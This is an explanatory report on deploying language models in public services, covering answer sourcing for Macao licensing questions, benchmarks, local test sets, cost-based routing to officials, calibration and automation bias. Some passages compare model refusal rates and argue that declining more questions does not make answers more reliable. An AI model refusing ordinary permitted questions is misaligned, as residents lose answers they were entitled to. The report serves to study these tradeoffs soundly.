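Without dates and careful reading, the same question has at least three wrong answers, each with a real source.

| Answer | Where it comes from | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 working days | The system before July 2026 | Out of date |
| 2 working days | A minister's promise while the law was still a bill | Never matched the official limit |
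| 35 working days | The current page for changing the plan of licensed premises | Correct for a different procedure |
| 12 working days | The current page for registration | Correct |

*Lawmakers pass bill on first reading to simplify licensing for F&B establishments* (Marques, 2025), a news report, contains both the 40 and the 2. The agency can remove the 40 with end dates and the 2 by keeping news out of the store. The 35 is more dangerous because it comes from an official, current page that is also titled *License and Registration Certificate of Food and Beverage Establishments*, in a sentence that differs from the correct one only in the number.

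A repealed rule can get through in the same way. Restaurants used to notify the Municipal Affairs Bureau of their price lists, but the bureau's *License for Food and Beverage Establishments* (2026) states that this service has not applied since the new law took effect. If the store still holds a copy from June without an end date, the model may tell an owner to file a price list and cite a real government page. The owner would then waste time looking for a form that no longer exists. Staff should still keep the old page, with an end date of 30 June, because it is the right source if another owner asks whether they should have filed a price list in May 2026.

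Copying an official list of laws would not supply those dates. The Macao Government's *Related legislations* lists a 1996 decree-law on hotels and similar businesses and the 2021 hotel law with their publication dates, but someone still has to work out which parts of the older law still apply, and to whom.

In English, the registration page covers small units that need no construction work, but the licence page includes establishments in heritage protection zones without mentioning work. An 80-square-metre shop in such a zone that needs no work therefore seems to fall under both. A programmer who simply picked one reading would be deciding the matter for every such shop. The English text is only for reference, so the programmer should check the Chinese and Portuguese versions and, if they are also unclear, ask the bureau.

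### When the system should refuse

The Macao proposal requires the system to refuse, and call an official, when it has no source. A result from the Georgetown experiments supports this rule. When the document giving Georgia's certification period (how long a household's benefits run before renewal) was missing from the store, GPT-4o gave a wrong value instead of leaving the entry blank.

The rule checks that a source exists, but the model can still misread it. When the Georgetown researchers gave GPT-4o Georgia's policy manual and asked who was eligible for SNAP, the answer began with an age range of 53 to 59. Those figures were in the manual, but they were not a general condition for food aid. In the German tests, the models had the right version of the law and usually reached the right outcome, but their legal reasoning earned full marks in only about half the answers. As a second check,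 an official or another model can compare each claim in a draft with the exact sentence cited for it.

Refusing to answer questions also creates work for officials. Suppose residents ask 1,000 questions a day, and the system finds sources to support answers to 850 and refuses the other 150. At six minutes each, the refused questions take officials 15 hours. If the model misreads its source in 4% of the answers it gives, 34 residents receive a wrong answer with a citation. Doubling the refusals to 300 would double the staff time, and would prevent errors only if the model would have answered some of the additional refused questions incorrectly.

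A model that declines more questions may not give more reliable answers. On 84 German questions that each involved several legal provisions, GPT-5.2 declined to answer 20 and reached a fully correct outcome on 48. Claude Opus 4.5, with the same search method, declined none and was fully correct on 62. Each was therefore fully correct on about three-quarters of the questions it answered, though the comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways.

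A partial refusal is often better than a full one. The system could give the noodle-shop owner the fee and the 12-day limit, and send only the heritage question to an official. Staff should also read the refused questions every week. If 60 of the 150 each day concern one missing fee schedule, adding that schedule to the system's store saves six hours a day.

### How well models answer public-service questions

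The Open Data Institute, a British research body, built the largest test of this kind, *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026). A language model wrote its 22,066 questions and answers from 2,781 pages of the UK government's website. The researchers ran seven models on 7,355 of the questions and four OpenAI models on a sample of 500. The models had no search, so they had to answer from memory.

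The score combines precision, the share of a model's claims that the expected answer supports, with recall, the number of supported claims divided by the number of expected facts and capped at 1. If the expected answer has six facts and the model makes ten claims, eight of them supported, precision is 0.8 and recall is 1. The combined score is

2 × 0.8 × 1 ÷ (0.8 + 1) = 0.89.

The eight claims could restate only five of the six facts and leave out the deadline, so a high score does not guarantee a complete answer.

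Average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87. The models declined to answer at most 1.4% of questions and made between 5 and 17 more claims than the expected answer contained. Most answers were good, but the bad ones were hard to predict. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* gives examples of wrong answers from two models: that adding an ex-partner's name to a birth certificate required a court order, and that Guardian's Allowance, which supports people raising a child whose parents have died, was only for guardians of a child who had died. These were small models, and newer ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

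Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) is harder, because SNAP rules vary by state and sometimes by county. Experts checked 459 questions and wrote roughly seven criteria for a good answer to each. Thirteen models then answered 230 of the questions. With web search and the chance to ask follow-up questions, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 71.7% of the criteria. On average, the models met 42.9% without either aid, 49.5% with search, 50.0% with follow-up questions and 56.3% with both.

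Models did worst on local office procedures, such as rescheduling a missed interview, and on some recent changes in the law. Much of that information is in unpublished state manuals, so a better model would not find it. An agency has those manuals and can add them to its store.

Vals AI has since archived the test, saying that performance had "saturated". The word usually means that models score close to full marks, but no published score reached 75%. Scores may have stopped rising because the missing information limited them, or because of the grading. The model that graded the answers agreed with the experts on only 80.6% of the criteria they both checked, and it was usually the stricter when they disagreed, so the real scores may be a few points higher. "Saturated" here does not mean that agencies can now trust models with benefit questions.

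### Building a local test set

None of these tests shows whether a system can answer the noodle-shop question, so the agency has to write its own. A good start is 300 real questions from its hotline and counters, with names removed and the original wording kept. For each question, two officials agree on the source, the date the answer applies to, and the points a correct answer must contain. If each official spends 20 minutes on each question, this takes 200 hours in total. Majithia and colleagues offer free software that drafts questions and answers from a government website, but officials would have to correct the drafts, which will repeat the website's errors and omissions.

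Real questions will not cover every way of failing, so the officials should add some on purpose:

- the same question dated 30 June and 1 July 2026, to test whether the system changes its answer
- questions about which version of a rule was in force on a given day, a type that *LexKairos* (2026) uses
- questions that the store cannot answer, to test refusal
- near misses, such as registering a shop and changing the plan of a licensed one
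- the same question in Cantonese, written Chinese and Portuguese

To check rules written as code, the agency can follow Bae and compare the program's results with officials' decisions on a few hundred past applications. Where they differ, the error may be in the program or in the official's decision.

A model can grade the answers if officials first check its grading on a sample. They should count dangerous errors separately, because an average can hide them. For example, an answer that gets the fee, the form and the address right but not the deadline to appeal would score 75%.

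The agency reruns the test after every change to the model, the store or the law. Each question should be labelled with the rules it depends on, so that when Law no. 5/2026 changes, staff can find and rewrite the affected expected answers before the new rule takes effect. Otherwise the test will mark correct answers as wrong.

Small changes in a model's overall test score mean little. A score of 90% on 300 questions has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points either way. If a new model corrects 18 old mistakes and makes 12 new ones, the overall gain could easily be chance, but officials should still read all 12 new mistakes. If several concern the same benefit, the agency can keep the old model for that benefit until it finds the cause.

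## Routing each case to the machine or an official

Even a system that passes its local tests will get some cases wrong, so an office has to decide which outputs take effect directly and which go to an official first. In their Macao proposal, Cheong and colleagues call their method "dynamic confidence". They classify routine questions about procedures as high-confidence, and label the complaints, legal questions and emotional cases that go to officials "low confidence/high risk".

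That label merges confidence, the chance that an output is right, with risk, the harm done if it is wrong. The software may have 99% confidence in its instructions for cancelling a bus pass, but a widower asking about his late wife's pass may still need a person. Low confidence about which of two departments repairs a bench hardly matters, because a mistake would do little harm. A good routing rule accounts for confidence, risk and the time an official would spend on the case.

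### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the chance that the machine is right, C the cost of an error, r the cost of a review and e the official's error rate. If the office lets the output through, the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If it refers the case, it pays for the review and the official still makes some errors, so the expected cost is r + eC. Referring is cheaper when

r + eC < (1 − p)C.

Dividing by C and rearranging gives the rule: refer the case when

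p < 1 − e − r/C.

Suppose a review takes 15 minutes at $48 an hour, so r is $12, and officials get 2% of cases wrong.

| Error | C | r/C | Refer when p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pothole report goes to the wrong department | $24 | 50% | 48% |
| A claimant goes without benefit for a week | $400 | 3% | 95% |
| A household falls into arrears and has to move | $12,000 | 0.1% | about 98% |

However serious the error, the threshold never rises above 98%, because beyond that point the machine is more accurate than the official. An office therefore has to measure e, the official's error rate, which may be uncomfortably high. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data* describes software that turns employers' written injury reports into standard codes. *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* explains that a panel of experts recoded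 1,000 cases to provide the right answers. The software matched the panel on 74.3% of occupation codes and the manual process on 68.3%. With an error rate of nearly 32%, the $400 threshold would be 65%, not 95%.

C is even easier to get wrong, because much of it falls on residents. A mistaken refusal might cost the office $24 in staff time to correct and the claimant another $376 in late fees and missed payments. If the office counts only its own $24, its accounts won't show the mistake, but the threshold will drop from 95% to 48%, and refusals that are as likely to be wrong as right will go out unreviewed.

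Mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals have different consequences, so the two decisions need different cut-offs. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) use two cut-offs on one score. The system accepts cases above the upper one, rejects those below the lower one and sends the rest to reviewers. They also find ranges in which more review brings very little benefit. An office that never automates refusals would drop the lower cut-off and review everything beneath the upper one.

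### From the reject option to learning to defer

The rule extends one that C.-K. Chow developed for character recognition, in which a machine may decline to classify an unclear character. In the form given by *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the machine declines when its best answer has a probability of at most 1 − c, where c is the cost of declining as a fraction of the cost of an error. This is the formula above with c = r/C and an official who never errs. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule does not require the exact probability. If c is 0.2, it is enough to know whether p is above 0.8.

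Officials err more on some cases than on others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced "learning to defer" in *Predict Responsibly*. In this approach, software learns when to pass a case to a person by taking into account both its own accuracy and that person's. They prove that learning to defer reduces to a rule like Chow's when the person's expected error is the same on every case. In their example, a model that is poor at spotting an unusual, unpigmented skin cancer should normally pass such cases to the doctor, unless the doctor is even worse at spotting them.

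In a benefits office, officials might get 1% of disability claims wrong but 15% of claims that depend on self-employed accounts. If each error costs $400, the confidence thresholds for letting the machine decide are 96% for disability claims and 82% for self-employed claims. At 90% confidence, the machine should therefore decide a self-employed claim but send a disability claim to an official.

Madras and colleagues would also have the model defer less often on groups that the official treats unfairly. That might protect those people, but an office that knows an official is biased should address the bias directly. Their experiments used simulated decision-makers, whereas real officials change over time. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists changes in experts' behaviour and availability among the factors its analysis omits. If the only official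 who understands disability claims retires, the learned rule will keep sending those claims to a desk where nobody understands them. A separate error rate for each broad type of case is probably enough for most offices, since staff can update it by hand.

### Measuring calibration

All of this assumes that the software knows p. It has only a confidence score, and the score is useful as a probability only if it is calibrated, so that about 95 of every 100 outputs scored at 95% are right. To check, an office can draw 1,000 closed cases at random, have experienced officials decide each one without seeing the machine's answer, and group the results by score. The figures might look like this:

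| Score | Average score | Cases | Machine right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95–100% | 98% | 600 | 564 | 94% | 4 points |
| 80–95% | 90% | 250 | 205 | 82% | 8 points |
| Below 80% | 60% | 150 | 87 | 58% | 2 points |

In the top group, the office would expect 12 errors but get 36. At $400 an error, letting a case through without review costs $24 on average, while reviewing it costs $20, including the official's own errors. The office should therefore review the group, or divide it more finely to find the score above which the machine is right often enough to skip review.

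The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases:

0.60 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 + 0.15 × 2 = 4.7 points.

The result depends on how the office draws the groups. The Brier score needs no groups. It averages the squared difference between each confidence score and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A wrong answer given with 98% confidence adds about 0.96 to the sum being averaged, while one given with 60% confidence adds 0.36.

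Good calibration is not enough for routing. The machine was right in 856 of the 1,000 cases, so software that gave every case a score of 85.6% would have a calibration error of zero. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about any constant score. The office could not use identical scores to decide which cases to refer to an official. A useful score also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a property called discrimination. Miscalibration is much easier to fix than poor discrimination, because the office can replace each score with the accuracy it measured for cases with that score, but doing so cannot improve the order of the scores.

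The 2021 survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the scores are only estimates, as they always are in practice. The Bureau of Labor Statistics instead chose its threshold by testing each value from 0 to 100%. For each value, it used the codes assigned by the software to cases scoring above the threshold and the codes assigned by humans to those below, then compared the combined results with the experts' answers. An office can do the same with a few hundred well-checked cases, while also accounting for how serious the errors are and how much work the reviews take.

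### How far to trust a language model's confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for one. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 models with 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that only an eyewitness could answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had Brier scores of 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Guessing at random and reporting the true chance of being right would score 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367. Newer models have since replaced these, but an office can't assume they are better calibrated, since Flash-Lite was itself among Google's latest when tested.

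Within each generation, the larger models were better calibrated, which is a disadvantage for a town running a small model on one graphics card. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters output near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are correct.

Running a model locally has the compensating advantage that the agency can read the model's internal numbers as well as its words. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that these numbers contain a well-calibrated signal of accuracy that is almost unrelated to the confidence the model states. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tested how much access to these numbers helps. They had a 2-billion-parameter open-weight model answer 10,705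 questions, nearly all about a passage of text, and it got 81% right. For each kind of confidence score, they found how many answers an office could accept without review while keeping at least 95% of those answers correct.

| Source of the score | Calibration error | Accepted unreviewed | Accepted on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model states its confidence | 7 points | 0% | 0% |
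| The model judges its answer in a second step | 7 points | 0.5% | 0% |
| Probabilities of the words in the answer | 11 points | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| A small add-on trained to read the internal numbers | 22 points | 62.1% | 20.7% |

The add-on had the worst calibration but was by far the most useful. A standard rescaling cut its calibration error to 0.6 points without changing the order of the answers. Of the answers the add-on sent to reviewers, 43% were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers. However, training it takes tens of thousands of marked answers, which few councils have. A larger model would also be better at judging itself than the very small one used here.

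Another method is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, asked two small Qwen models each question 20 times. On medical exam questions, unanimous answers were right only 79% of the time for the larger model and 68% for the smaller, so even full agreement would not justify automation at a 95% accuracy threshold.

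Small changes to a model's instructions and settings can greatly change how many cases officials must review. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had an older model, GPT-4o, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into policy topics, using eight versions of the instructions and settings. The versions were about equally accurate, at 68% to 70%, but a rule that flagged any output scoring below 0.99 sent between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs for review, depending on the version. The lowest figure came from the version that reasoned step by step, where the procedure may have read the probability at a point before the final answer. An office could easily make that mistake and conclude that its model was nearly always sure. Yorke also found that 37 British and EU policy documents call for human oversight but do not consistently specify how organisations should report how cases reach reviewers.

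### Cases unlike the training data

The last column of the table shows the results when Alves and Vermeersch tested the add-on on six sets of questions it had not trained on. Even with a newly chosen threshold, the share of answers it could accept fell by two-thirds. With the old threshold, accuracy among the accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%, so the error rate among answers that nobody would have reviewed more than doubled.

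A new benefit, a change in the law or an epidemic can produce atypical cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) says it is wrong to assume that automated systems will hand such cases over to an official. A system may register high uncertainty and carry on because nobody built in a way for it to stop. The EDPS says a welfare system should alert an official when, for example, income records conflict with what the claimant declared, or a claimant describes hardship without documents to prove it.

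For 2020, the Bureau of Labor Statistics sent every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" to human coders. Its *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* shows that the automated share of occupation codes fell from 90% to 65% that year. The bureau then added the Covid cases to the training data, and the automated share of all codes recovered to about 92% for 2021–22. It fell again, to 81%, when a new classification of injuries took effect in 2023. Old examples did not correspond neatly to the new codes, and the automated share for the nature of the injury fell from 95% to 72%. The share for occupation, which the new scheme did not cover, rose from 83% to 89%. An office should therefore expect to need more reviewers in any month when the rules change.

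### When referrals exceed the staff

The threshold formula assumes that an official is available. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that much of the research on deferral leaves out limits on staff, which is a serious omission for a public office.

Suppose an office with calibrated scores receives 10,000 cases a month, and an error in any of them costs $400. Of these cases, 3,000 fall below the 95% threshold. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each takes 750 hours. The office's four officials each have 125 hours for reviews, for a total of 500 hours, which is enough for 2,000 cases.

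| Response | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep the threshold | 1,000 more cases join the backlog each month; after six months it holds three months' work |
| Lower the threshold to 85%, leaving 2,000 referrals | 1,000 cases averaging 90% confidence go through, with about 100 errors instead of 20 |
| Cut each review to 10 minutes | 90 more errors a month, if the officials' error rate rises from 2% to 5% |
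| Add two officials | $12,000 a month for 250 hours |

Lowering the threshold saves $12,000 in reviews and causes $32,000 in additional errors. An office that sets it at 85% is treating a $12 review as if it cost $52. Hiring is clearly the better choice here, but the office pays for the reviews while residents bear most of the cost of the errors, so the office will be tempted to lower the threshold instead. Even six officials would have no spare time to cover illness or a bad week.

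If the office can't add staff, it is right to lower the threshold somewhat, because each referral makes everyone behind it wait longer and that delay is part of the cost of a review. If the delay adds $8 to that cost, the threshold falls from 95% to 93%. Saketos and colleagues prove that the best threshold falls as the backlog grows. In their simulations, methods that accounted for the queue generally did far better than methods that ignored it whenever reviews could not keep up.

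However, a queue rule that the office wrote and costed beforehand is different from a manager's decision to move the threshold on a busy Friday. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, proposes setting the threshold on one sample, testing it on another, and forbidding anyone to relax it after seeing the test errors. If no threshold keeps errors within the agreed limits, the system may not run alone. A public body could also set a minimum threshold and log every change with the name of the person who made it.

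Officials' review hours are scarce, and giving them to the lowest-confidence cases first is a mistake if errors differ in cost. Reviewing a case at 90% confidence with $12,000 at stake saves $948 on average after paying for the review, while reviewing one at 60% confidence with $24 at stake loses about $3.

### Fixed rules or scores

A fixed rule, such as sending every refusal to a person, doesn't use the machine's score, so it works even if the score is poorly calibrated. Claimants can understand the rule and hold the office to it, and nobody can loosen it quietly. But it also sends officials many easy cases. If the machine is 99% sure that a claim fails, then by the formula, handing the case to an official with a 2% error rate slightly raises the chance of a mistake. The argument for reviewing it anyway is that the claimant deserves a hearing and may know facts that no record contains.

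The Macao design mostly applies fixed rules by topic, although it looks like a scoring system. The rules rely on software to recognise a complaint or a distressed resident, and the software can miss one. Cheong and colleagues report 90% accuracy in recognising intent and over 96% in final handling once people reviewed key points. If the two figures measure the same thing and officials are right 98% of the time, reaching 96% would take referring about 6% of cases if officials received only those the software got wrong, or 75% if cases were referred at random. The proposal does not give the share of cases that officials reviewed, so its results cannot show whether dynamic confidence works.

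A combination seems best, with fixed rules applied first and scores used for the remaining cases. If the software proposes to refuse 1,200 of the month's 10,000 cases, officials need 300 of the 500 hours to review those refusals. They can use the other 200 hours to review the 800 approvals where a review would save the most.

### Random checks of automated cases

Under either method, the office learns about errors mainly from the cases its officials see. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, describe this problem on social platforms, where people review only the posts an algorithm selects. Saketos and colleagues show how it can make a system worse. If the first few reviews at some confidence level happen to go well, a system that treats those results as reliable stops referring such cases and never gets the evidence that would correct its mistake. Complaints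 reveal only some of the other errors, since someone who receives too much money has little reason to complain.

The remedy is to select some automated cases at random and have an official decide them in full. Checking 200 of 8,000 cases a month takes 50 hours. If four are wrong, the estimated error rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 5%. After six months with the same share of errors, the range narrows to about 1.3% to 3%. Random checks measure the error rate and supply examples for recalibration, but the unchecked decisions remain automated rather than assisted.

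German law has allowed fully automated tax assessment since 2017, but it requires officials to examine the returns that a risk system flags, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*. The rest can go through without any official seeing them, according to *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (2021), a report by the state audit court, the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz. The court's earlier report, *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), states that the system must also select enough returns at random for a comprehensive check. Officials normally deal only with the points that the system flags, but they must look beyond those points in the randomly selected returns.

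The value of the checks depends on how carefully officials do them. Bavaria's audit court, the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof, found shortcomings in how tax officials handled the randomly selected cases, and in June 2023 the state parliament's budget committee asked the government to report on improvements. According to the court's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer*, the finance ministry replied in November 2024 that it had taken concrete measures. An official who knows that the software found nothing wrong with a return will expect to find nothing either. An office can avoid this by mixing the random cases into the ordinary queue, unmarked and without their scores.

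## Making the official's review work

The routing formula used a fixed 2% error rate for officials, whatever the machine proposes. In practice, an official who has read a wrong answer is more likely to make a mistake than one who has read no answer. The true error rate therefore depends on what the office shows officials during the review, how long it gives them, and what happens to them if they disagree with the machine.

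### What has to be true for review to help

The argument for review is that the machine makes mistakes and officials catch them. It rests on four claims:

- The official knows, or can find out, something that reveals the mistake.
- The official notices the mistake even after reading the machine's answer.
- The official has the power to overrule the machine and is willing to use it.
- Officials prevent more harm by correcting wrong outputs than they cause by overruling right ones.

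Suppose software proposes to suspend a claimant's benefit because their pay doubled in March, but a payslip in the file shows that the employer paid two months' wages at once. The review works only if the official opens the payslip, trusts it over the software's proposal and can cancel the suspension. Even then, the office may gain nothing overall if the official also cancels several correct suspensions.

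Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, adopt a similar list for the individual reviewer. The reviewer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, control over their own state (which an exhausted reviewer lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. But a reviewer who has all of these could still add more errors than they remove, so an office also has to count both.

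*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the American scholar Ben Green, argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they are poor at judging an algorithm's quality and at choosing which outputs to overrule. A promise of review can then do harm by letting a government adopt a tool it could not otherwise justify. Green would require agencies to show in advance that the tool suits the decision and that the planned form of review works.

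Officials do sometimes catch the machine's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined an American child-abuse hotline whose screening tool showed some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They could also check the scores independently against the caller's account.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, reply that no single reviewer should have to catch everything. In their design, a reviewer corrects individual outputs, developers look for patterns across many cases, and compliance officers enforce the rules. An analyst with 5,000 refusals can tell that the software refuses migrants too often, which an official can't tell from one refused claim. Gaube and colleagues still accept Green's point that some oversight may not be humanly possible, and warn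 that poor designs give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

Green's demand for evidence still stands despite both replies, because the hotline is one office with an unusually good independent source, and extra layers help little if the people in each assume that another layer is checking. An agency should therefore test its reviewers as it tests its software.

### What caseworkers did with good and bad advice

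In a Los Angeles experiment reported in *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations that help people apply for benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP, such as whether an elderly client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The researchers based the questions on mistakes recorded in official quality checks, and two experts confirmed the correct answer to each.

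The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work without advice and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. They selected these suggestions in advance from real model outputs to set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels from 53% to 100%. The results therefore remain useful even though the suggestions came from older models.

| Accuracy of the advice | Caseworkers' average score |
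|---|---|
| No advice | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

The most accurate chatbot advice raised caseworkers' scores by 27 percentage points, but good chatbots were enough to produce most of that gain. Gosciak and colleagues call this levelling-off the "AI underreliance plateau", where underreliance means rejecting correct machine advice. On hard questions, caseworkers scored 22% without advice and 65% with a perfect chatbot, although copying its answers would have given them 100%. Once the chatbot's accuracy passed about 80%, caseworkers began to score lower than the chatbot they were checking.

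Caseworkers also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, or practically zero. Caseworkers reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality.

For 35 of the questions, the researchers could compare the effects of right and wrong suggestions. Right suggestions raised the share of correct answers from 38% to 73%, while wrong ones cut it to 18.5%. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy the most on easy questions, where they turned many correct answers into mistakes.

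These figures show how accurate advice has to be before it helps. On easy questions, caseworkers answered 75.0% correctly without advice, 85.4% with right advice and 29.7% with wrong advice. If a is the share of advice that is right, the break-even point is where

85.4a + 29.7(1 − a) = 75.0,

so a = 45.3 ÷ 55.7, or about 81%.

| Questions | Number | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice | Break-even accuracy |
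|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium | 11 | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard | 20 | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

The 81% is a rough figure because it rests on only four easy questions. It rises to about 90% in estimates that also use the easy questions that never appeared with wrong advice, and to 86% among caseworkers who passed an attention check. The researchers also sorted the questions by how well the unaided caseworkers had answered them, so a few lucky guesses could have made a question look easy. That would make the figure for easy questions too high and the figure for hard questions too low.

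The gap between easy and hard questions is too large for these problems to explain. Nava's chatbot, which inspired the experiment, answered 85% of the questions correctly. At that accuracy, its advice would do about as much harm as good on easy questions. On hard ones, almost any chatbot would have helped, because the accuracy needed to improve results is below the 20% to 25% that blind guessing would score. An office should therefore find out which questions its staff answer well unaided, and withhold the advice on those unless the software is clearly more accurate than they are.

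The results would probably differ in a benefits office. These caseworkers do not decide claims, and the officials who do have more training in SNAP. The researchers also chose difficult questions and asked participants not to look anything up, whereas an official can check the manual. About 37% of participants failed the attention check, though their scores were not significantly lower. Caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with advice and 38 without it, so the advice saved almost no time.

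### Why other experiments give different answers

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments that found no automation bias. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. People who believed an algorithm had made the prediction were no more likely to follow it than people who believed a human expert had.

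The second experiment also tested whether people use advice selectively. Participants were more willing to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, they did not find this pattern, and they again found no automation bias. They suggest that the civil servants were unusually alert to discrimination because the experiment came shortly after the childcare benefits affair, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results.

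The Dutch and Los Angeles results are compatible because the researchers made different comparisons. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared bad advice from a machine with bad advice from a person, while Gosciak and colleagues compared bad advice with no advice at all. An official who follows bad advice from a machine as often as bad advice from a colleague shows no automation bias by the Dutch study's measure, but may still stop the wrong person's benefit.

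*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which people follow the machine without consulting easily available evidence, from a strong form, in which they know the evidence and follow the machine anyway. The Dutch experiments mainly tested for the strong form, because participants had the contradicting evidence in front of them. An official who has forty files to clear and needs three clicks to open a payslip is more at risk of the weak form.

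The European Commission's researchers found a different problem, that people who often ignored a discriminatory system still discriminated. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two job or loan applicants 12 times. Their pay depended on how many sums a chosen applicant had solved, or how much money the applicant had paid back to a lender, earlier in the study. Some had no AI, while others saw recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

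Participants were equally likely to follow either system, but followed neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the recommendation. Yet the recommendations changed who was chosen. Without AI, participants favoured women. With the fair system that preference disappeared, and with the generic system it turned into a preference for men. The fair system did not remove their bias over nationality.

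Even weak influence can have this effect. Suppose reviewers compare 1,000 pairs of equally qualified men and women and, left alone, choose the man in 480. Now suppose they use a system that always prefers the man, and defer to it in 10% of pairs. They choose the man in all 100 of those pairs and in 432 of the 900 they decide themselves, for a total of 532. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

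Expertise protects people in some studies but not others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found participants from the United States Military Academy less prone to automation bias than the general public, and suggests that training in decision-making and in AI can reduce the risk. But the EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their experience. In Los Angeles, years of experience made little difference to scores.

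Experience may help mostly when people can check the machine independently. The hotline staff had the caller's account, while a radiologist has only the image that the software has already labelled. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reviews earlier research that found complex tasks and time pressure can increase overreliance. An office that can't hire more experienced people can still give its officials better evidence and more time.

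### Designing what the official sees

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, lists measures that EU institutions can use to assess their own arrangements for human intervention. Other public bodies could also use most of it. However, the measures are recommendations, and the evidence behind them varies.

Having officials reach their own view before they see the machine's has some experimental support. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) cites a 2021 experiment, *To Trust or to Think*, on "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they accept an answer. In the experiment, these designs reduced overreliance, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. An office that chooses a design by asking staff which they prefer may therefore pick a less effective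 one.

In casework, the official would record a provisional decision with a one-line reason, and the software would then show its output. If the two differed, the official would go back to the file before deciding. This takes time, and people may cling to their first answer, which would make underreliance worse. It works best for questions that staff usually get right unaided, because wrong advice did the most damage on those questions in Los Angeles. On unfamiliar questions, officials probably gain more from seeing the advice immediately. The provisional decisions would also let the office track how well its staff do without the software.

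Showing sources addresses the weak form of automation bias because it makes the evidence easy to check. The EDPS wants officials to be able to trace every decision to its grounds. For the claimant whose pay appeared to double, the screen should show the payslip and the income rule side by side, with the relevant lines marked, instead of summarizing them. The official can then see that the payslip covers two months.

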